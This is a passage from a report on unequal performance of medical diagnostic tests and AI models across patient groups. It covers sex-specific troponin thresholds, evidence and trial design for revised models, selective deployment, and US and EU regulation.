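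Women also received less treatment when the diagnosis was clear. Among patients with the usual kind of heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram after the switch. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors may be less willing to investigate when troponin is only slightly raised, as it was in most of the women whom only the new test identified. They say bias among doctors may also have contributed.

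Treatment may also work less well for some women. Among men, those who had a stent or bypass surgery had about half the odds of another heart attack or cardiovascular death as those who did not (odds ratio 0.51), while among women the odds ratio was 0.90. Doctors chose whom to treat, so this comparison cannot measure how well the procedures worked. But women are more likely than men to have heart attacks caused by a tear in an artery or disease of the small vessels, for example, and trials of heart treatments have included too few women.

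The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If earlier detection reduced the rate of further heart attacks and deaths by a fifth among women whom only the new test identified, the rate among all women with heart damage would fall by only about 5%, because the newly identified women had 23% of the events. That drop is well within the trial's margin of error. Detecting the benefit among the newly identified women alone would take about 2,400 of them before the switch and 2,400 after it, but the trial had 1,470 altogether.

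A case in Favaro (2026), *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, shows how a low troponin reading and a doctor's expectations can reinforce each other. Doctors told a 47-year-old woman with chest pain that her troponin was too low for a heart attack, and considered her low-risk because of her age. She insisted on further tests, and an angiogram found a 90% blockage. After she received a stent, her pain came back, and the hospital repeatedly sent her home because her troponin was not very high. On a later visit, she refused to leave and then had another heart attack.

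A better prediction model could run into the same problems. Flagging more patients from an underserved group helps them only if doctors act on the warning, the hospital has room to treat them and the treatment works for them. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, a commentator on the trial similarly said that better testing needs a plan for using the results.

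### Separating the threshold from the test

High-STEACS changed the test and the thresholds at the same time, so it cannot show what the separate thresholds achieved alone. The new test has a single threshold for both sexes, 26 nanograms per liter. At least 569 of the 1,470 additional women had levels above it, so the new test would have identified them without a separate threshold for women. The rate of further heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths was about 13% both in these women and in those with levels between 16 and 26. This suggests that the women identified only by the lower threshold were also at real risk.

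*Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* (Bima, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about separate thresholds for women and men. Using separate thresholds changed the diagnosis of only 27 patients, or 0.4% of those in the study. Twelve women gained a diagnosis of heart attack and 15 men lost one. The single threshold already worked about equally well for both sexes, and separate thresholds introduced a difference in performance between the sexes.

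The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Scottish hospitals had been using an older test with a much higher threshold, which missed more women. Lee and colleagues expected a smaller effect at hospitals that already used a lower threshold. Bima's result also depends on how doctors made the final diagnosis. That diagnosis relies partly on troponin, so doctors may have been less likely to give it to a woman whose level counted as normal. If so, the study overestimates how well the single threshold works for women.

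The Canadian trial CODE-MI should give a clearer answer, because it changes only the threshold for women. Its 30 hospitals switch to the lower threshold at different times, in random order. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists a planned enrollment of 24,000 patients. Over two years, the researchers will track deaths from any cause, new heart attacks, hospital stays for heart failure, urgent procedures to open arteries, and costs. The trial has stopped recruiting, but no results appear to have been published. A Danish trial of new thresholds was still enrolling in February 2026. *Evaluating sex-specific troponin levels for diagnosing heart attacks* lists 22 sites and a planned 7,500 patients for that trial.

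Without waiting for these results, the heart associations wrote in their 2026 definition that separate thresholds for women and men are necessary to identify heart damage and avoid systematic bias against women. Many of the faster procedures that emergency departments use to rule out a heart attack still have the same thresholds for both sexes.

### How many studies follow patients

Reviews of bias mitigation find little evidence from data beyond the original test set. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* graded 16 studies published from 2018 to 2024.

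| Kind of evidence | Studies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tested on data from an independent hospital, population or dataset | 4 |
| Partly tested in this way | 1 |
| Tested prospectively or used in actual care | 0 |

Even less is known about patient groups than these numbers suggest. Of the four studies with a full external test, one dealt with skin color, one with hospitals in richer and poorer countries, one with differences in how laboratories stain tissue, and one with groups of surgeons. At least six of the 16 studies were about problems such as rare diagnoses rather than demographic groups. Only Barda and colleagues' study checked calibration directly for each patient group, and it had no external test.

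The review's search ended in October 2024, so it may have missed newer trials, but other recent reviews describe similar weaknesses. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (2026), which covers medical imaging in the United States, found mostly retrospective studies and little external validation of commercial systems. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025) examined models that hospitals had put into use and found that developers had assessed calibration for only a third of them.

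None of the 16 studies followed patients whose doctors used a model revised for an underserved group. The more promising remedies were tested only on past records: Obermeyer and colleagues' new target for extra care, Barda and colleagues' recalibration, and Afrose and colleagues' group-specific models.

### A study that would settle the question

*Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* (2024) recommends testing a model on outside data, monitoring it in use, and running randomized trials, with attention to patient groups at every stage. For a model revised to help one group, the most useful trial would compare it with the original model, because comparing it with no model could not show what the revision added.

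The software would run both models on every patient but show doctors only one result. Researchers would then know which patients the revision affects, as in High-STEACS. They could randomly assign patients to the two models, or whole hospitals if switching between models would confuse doctors.

The main outcome should be one that the model cannot change just by flagging more people. Deaths, emergency admissions and cancers found at a late stage are better measures than the number of new diagnoses, which would rise even if the extra diagnoses helped nobody. The researchers should also record whether doctors ordered tests and started treatment, because otherwise they could not explain a disappointing result. They should report outcomes for every group, in case the revision harms patients outside the group it was meant to help.

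Such a trial needs many patients from the group. Suppose the revised model changes the advice for 5% of them, and 20% of these patients would have a bad outcome under the original model but 15% under the revised one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each model must be tested on about 900 affected patients, which requires 18,000 members of the group. If the group makes up 10% of all patients, the trial needs 360,000 patients in total for the two models.

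Running both models on everyone greatly reduces the number of patients needed, because it shows the researchers whom the revision affects. Without that information, they would have to compare all members of the group. They would then need about 68,000 members per model instead of 18,000, assuming that 2% of the unaffected patients have a bad outcome under either model. Assigning whole hospitals rather than individual patients to each model would increase the numbers further, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

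A smaller trial could measure whether patients receive treatment instead of whether their health improves. If the revision raised the share of affected patients who receive a treatment from 30% to 45%, about 160 affected patients per model would be enough, or 3,200 members of the group. This is a reasonable substitute only if earlier trials have shown that the treatment helps patients like these, as they had not for many of the women identified in High-STEACS.

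Monitoring has to continue after the trial, but declines in performance take longer to detect in small groups. If a model's sensitivity for a group fell from a known 85% to 75%, a hospital would need about 110 cases of the disease in that group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 20 cases a year, that would take more than five years, so hospitals that use the same model should pool their results.

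Ordinary records can also mislead the people who monitor the model. Patients the model does not flag may never have a definitive test, so its missed cases stay hidden unless the hospital tests a random sample of these patients. And if doctors successfully treat the patients the model flags, fewer of them will have the predicted event, which can make an accurate model look as if it overestimates risk.

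## What should happen to a model once a gap is known?

Collecting data, correcting labels or running a trial can take years, and in the meantime a hospital has to decide whether and how to use the model it has. It can use the model for everyone and warn doctors about the gap, withhold it from the affected group, withhold it from everyone, or send the group's cases to specialists. The size of the gap is a poor guide to this choice, which should depend mainly on whether the model finds more disease in that group than current care does.

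### Comparing the model with current care

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Clinicians working without the model find 70% of cases in both groups, and the model finds 90% in the majority. The table shows how many cases each choice would miss if the model found 75% or 60% of cases in the minority. The last row assumes specialists would find 80%.

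| Choice | Missed in majority | Missed in minority, if the model finds 75% | Missed in minority, if the model finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model for everyone | 90 | 25 | 40 |
| Withhold it from the minority | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Withhold it from everyone | 270 | 30 | 30 |
| Send minority cases to specialists | 90 | 20 | 20 |

If the model finds 75% of minority cases, withholding it from minority patients would mean missing five more of their cases, even though the model works much better for the majority. If it finds only 60%, using it for minority patients would mean missing ten more than ordinary care does. Withholding the model from everyone would mean missing 180 more majority cases and finding no more minority cases than ordinary care does. A hospital that looked only at the gap in sensitivity would still choose this option, because it is the only one that leaves no gap.

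The hospital needs to know how well clinicians diagnose minority patients, because they may miss more cases in that group too, as dermatologists seemed to on dark skin in the study by Daneshjou and colleagues. If clinicians in the example found only 60% of minority cases, a model that found 60% would be as good as they are, and withholding it would not protect anyone.

False alarms matter too. If the model finds five more cases in minority patients than clinicians do but wrongly flags 200 more healthy people, it causes 40 unnecessary referrals for each extra case it finds. That might be acceptable if the next step is a quick look at the skin, but not if it is a lung biopsy.

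Often the hospital will not have enough cases to tell whether the model or its clinicians are better at finding disease in minority patients. If the model finds 75 of 100 minority cases, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 82%, which includes the clinicians' 70%. To distinguish 75% from 70% reliably, a study would need about 1,250 cases in each of two separate samples, or fewer if the model and the clinicians judge the same patients. Until the hospital has enough cases, clinicians can examine minority patients as usual and use the model only to flag additional ones, never to rule out disease. If clinicians find 70 of the 100 cases and the model finds a third of the rest, together they find 80, but patients get the false alarms from both.

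### What a warning can do

Adding a warning is the easiest option. The package insert that Roller and colleagues propose would describe the training data, report each group's results, and name groups that are probably underrepresented. Doctors could then judge when to override the model or ignore it.

That helps only if doctors have another way to find the disease. Suppose the model misses 40 of the 100 minority cases. If doctors respond to the warning by examining every minority patient the model cleared, and find half of the missed cases, 20 are still missed, but if they have no time for this, all 40 are. Doctors also can't tell from the insert which of the model's answers are wrong.

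Sending the whole group to specialists avoids that problem but uses scarce time. At ten minutes each, 2,000 minority patients would need about 333 hours of specialists' time. If those hours come from other patients' appointments, the hospital also has to count the cases missed among those patients.

### The case for selective deployment

Selective deployment means releasing a model for groups where it works well and withholding it from groups where it probably works badly or unpredictably. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends this approach with two cases.

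Breast cancer is the easier case. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used data from almost a million women to build a model that predicts how patients will do with different treatments, and released it only for women. About one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, so data on men are scarce, and hormonal differences make it risky to apply women's results to them. Men with the disease are 35% more likely to die of it than women. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that waiting for a model that works for men would have denied many women an immediate benefit. Including men too early could have led to the wrong treatment for them and perhaps worse predictions for women, while leaving men out made them no worse off than before.

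Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a harder case. In the United States, one patient with dark skin gets it for every 30 with light skin, but unlike men, people with dark skin have suffered a long history of injustice in medicine, which may be one reason for the shortage of data. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, an app that assesses skin conditions from photographs, to people of all skin tones in Europe. Only 46 of the model's 16,530 training samples and one of its 4,146 validation samples showed the darkest of six skin types, and those 47 samples had to cover 26 conditions. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but there was no prospective trial of the app and no public information about its performance in use.

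Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore argue that Google's decision should depend on whether the app does people with dark skin more good than harm. It may give them more false alarms but also bring more of them to a specialist and to effective treatment. If the good outweighs the harm, Google should offer the app to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. If the harm is greater, Google should offer it only to people with light skin while urgently collecting more data, because releasing it to everyone would sacrifice some patients for the benefit of others.

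They consider the obvious comparison with an emergency room that turns away patients with dark skin. A hospital could end that exclusion by changing its policy, but no policy can produce an accurate model without the necessary data. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, since the data may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to reach the patients. This seriously weakens their argument in the melanoma case. Google was worth about $1.5 trillion and could presumably have paid for representative photographs, so the argument has to assume that money could not have solved the problem quickly.

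Their two cases also involve diseases that are rare in the excluded group. They warn against applying the same reasoning to diabetes, which is more common in people with darker skin and for which developers have ample opportunity to collect data.

### Two tiers, weak incentives and stigma

Critics can object that patients who already have worse health should not have to wait while others benefit. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that anyone who rejects all such delays would also have to deny women the Cambridge model until it worked for men. They appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra but limited weight to benefits for the worse off. In the example of 1,000 patients, even very large extra weight would not justify withholding the model from everyone, because this finds no more minority cases than selective deployment does. Withholding the model could help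 the minority only if it made the developer repair it sooner.

The reply also depends on the excluded group's care not getting worse. That could happen if a hospital employs fewer clinicians once the model reads most scans, or if false alarms among the majority fill the specialists' appointments. If clinicians then found 60% of minority cases instead of 70%, the minority would lose as much as it would from using the worse model. Vandersluis and Savulescu want excluded patients to get better care than before, including quicker, subsidized access to clinicians better trained in diagnosing diverse patients.

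Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that some very small groups may never get a model, because they think using a model on patients it cannot handle is more dangerous than leaving them out. For larger groups, they want developers to collect data even when it costs more per person, with government funding if necessary. The more disadvantaged the group, the smaller the expected benefit needed to justify the cost.

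The strongest objection to selective deployment is that it removes much of the company's incentive to repair the model. Suppose a model earns $10 million a year and the excluded group would add another 3%. Leaving the group out costs the company $300,000 a year. If it could sell nothing until the model worked for everyone, each year of delay would cost more than $10 million. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge the problem and want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out a suitable plan to end it on time. Permission that expired on a fixed date would restore more of the incentive than a promise would. Vandersluis and Savulescu also point out that products already on the market can work badly for minorities without anyone disclosing it, so a ban on selective deployment would not by itself protect these patients.

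Exclusion can also stigmatize. A clinic that refuses to use a tool on people with dark skin may seem to care less about them, whatever its reasons. Vandersluis and Savulescu do not answer this objection directly. They argue that excluded patients' dignity requires developers to explain the exclusion and say when it will end, and that communities with little trust in medicine may prefer others to go first. But a public explanation makes the exclusion more visible.

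A clinic could instead exclude individual images that the model cannot handle. Software can estimate how uncertain a prediction is or how much an image differs from the training data, but Vandersluis and Savulescu cite research that casts doubt on these estimates. DermAssist appears to have sent doubtful images to a human reviewer before users saw a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare this to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. Users may get a good answer without knowing that it came from a person, and the service is hard to expand.

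If a clinic cannot reliably identify the patients a model would harm, Vandersluis and Savulescu favor delaying the model for everyone. Even a clinic that can identify them may need to exclude several groups. For example, a breast cancer model might have too little data on trans women and very young women as well as on men.

### Versions that drift apart

A hospital that keeps using a weak model may try to improve it with its own patients' records. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) includes a chapter, written with Robert Sparrow, on medical systems that keep learning after release. Such a system's performance can vary over time, and between places at the same moment.

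Suppose two hospitals each retrain a model that finds 80% of cases in a minority group. The first treats 400 such cases a year, and its version reaches 88%. The second treats ten a year, and its version falls to 72%. A package insert that gives 80% is then wrong at both hospitals, and how well the model works for a minority patient depends on where that patient lives. The second hospital will not notice the decline, because with ten cases it means about one extra miss a year. A hospital with so few cases should keep the original model, or adopt a new version only after testing it on patients from several hospitals.

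### What the law requires

Three sets of rules affect these choices. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. The FDA has guidance on changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices.

| | US rule on decision tools | FDA guidance on planned changes | EU AI Act |
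|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Device manufacturers | Mainly developers |
| Find the gap? | Only indirectly, by identifying tools that use race, sex or age | Recommends testing by group | Requires a check of the data for bias |
| Disclose it? | Optional | Recommends updated labeling | Yes, where appropriate |
| Repair it? | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination | No, but it can speed up a repair | Requires measures against harmful bias |
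| Limit the use of race or sex? | More scrutiny, but no ban | No ban | No ban, but strict limits on ethnicity data |

### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, HHS explicitly applied this ban to decision tools. Under 45 CFR 92.210 (2024), an organization must make "reasonable efforts" to identify which of its tools take any of these characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. HHS explained in the Federal Register that the rule covers tools ranging from paper flowcharts to AI, including software that insurers use to approve treatment. It does not cover billing or scheduling tools that have no effect on clinical decisions.

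The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not on how well they work for each group. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and many chest X-ray models take only the image. A hospital that searched for tools with race as an input could miss both, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to them.

HHS has sometimes read the duty more broadly. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organizations, gives pulse oximeters as an example of a tool that may require action, although they do not take the patient's race as an input. The office suggests training staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble and auditing how they use the device. It also lists telling patients about a risky tool as one of several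 options. HHS expects more from a large hospital with a health equity officer than from a small practice.

Section 92.210 does not ban race as an input. According to the letter, race draws more scrutiny than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. A hospital may keep the old kidney equation that adjusts for race if it makes reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients do not lose referrals or places on transplant lists because of the equation.

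The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations to the extent that they defined sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Section 92.210 is not among those parts.

A more recent change may matter more for gaps between ethnic groups. In July 2026, HHS removed liability for disparate impact (unequal effects without intent) from its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the changes apply only to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and HHS did not say in its announcement how the change affects section 92.210. So it is unclear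 whether HHS would act against a hospital whose model unintentionally misses more disease in Black patients.

The change could also make some remedies legally riskier. According to LeadingAge, HHS removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they served inadequately. HHS had already said in its 2024 explanation that programs for specific populations must not discriminate by race or sex, though they may offer special benefits to children or older adults. A hospital therefore faces more legal risk if it withholds a model from one ethnic group, or builds a model for that group, than if it does the same for an age group. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that the law in many countries may favor using a model for everyone, even when that harms some patients.

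### FDA plans for future changes

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device, lets the manufacturer make specified changes later without another submission. The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

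A plan can cover improvements for a subgroup. For example, a manufacturer might commit to retraining a skin cancer model once it has 500 new biopsy-confirmed cases on dark skin. It could promise to release the new version only if sensitivity rises on dark skin and falls by no more than one percentage point on light skin. Adding a group the FDA never authorized the device for is harder, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

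Under the guidance, manufacturers should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between sites, which would bring local versions like those in the two-hospital example under review. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not require manufacturers to repair a gap. A plan permits a manufacturer to make a change without setting a deadline for it.

### The EU AI Act

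The AI Act goes further than either set of American rules in requiring developers to look for bias. Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom it will be used. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not require equal performance, so a developer could meet these requirements and still have a model that performs worse for one group, for instance because the disease is harder to detect in that group.

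Developers must disclose some gaps. Roller and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires the instructions for use to describe, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Hospitals have to follow those instructions, so a developer can use them to limit a model to certain patients.

To find a gap between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, keep it from other organizations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They need a separate legal basis to use ethnicity as an ordinary model input. Sex and age are easier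 to use because the law does not treat them as especially sensitive.

Under the 2024 text, the requirements apply from August 2026 for emergency triage systems and from August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices. It also proposed letting more developers, and organizations that use AI, process sensitive data to correct bias. Developers should check the text in force for the final dates and conditions. Under either timetable, the requirements do not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026.
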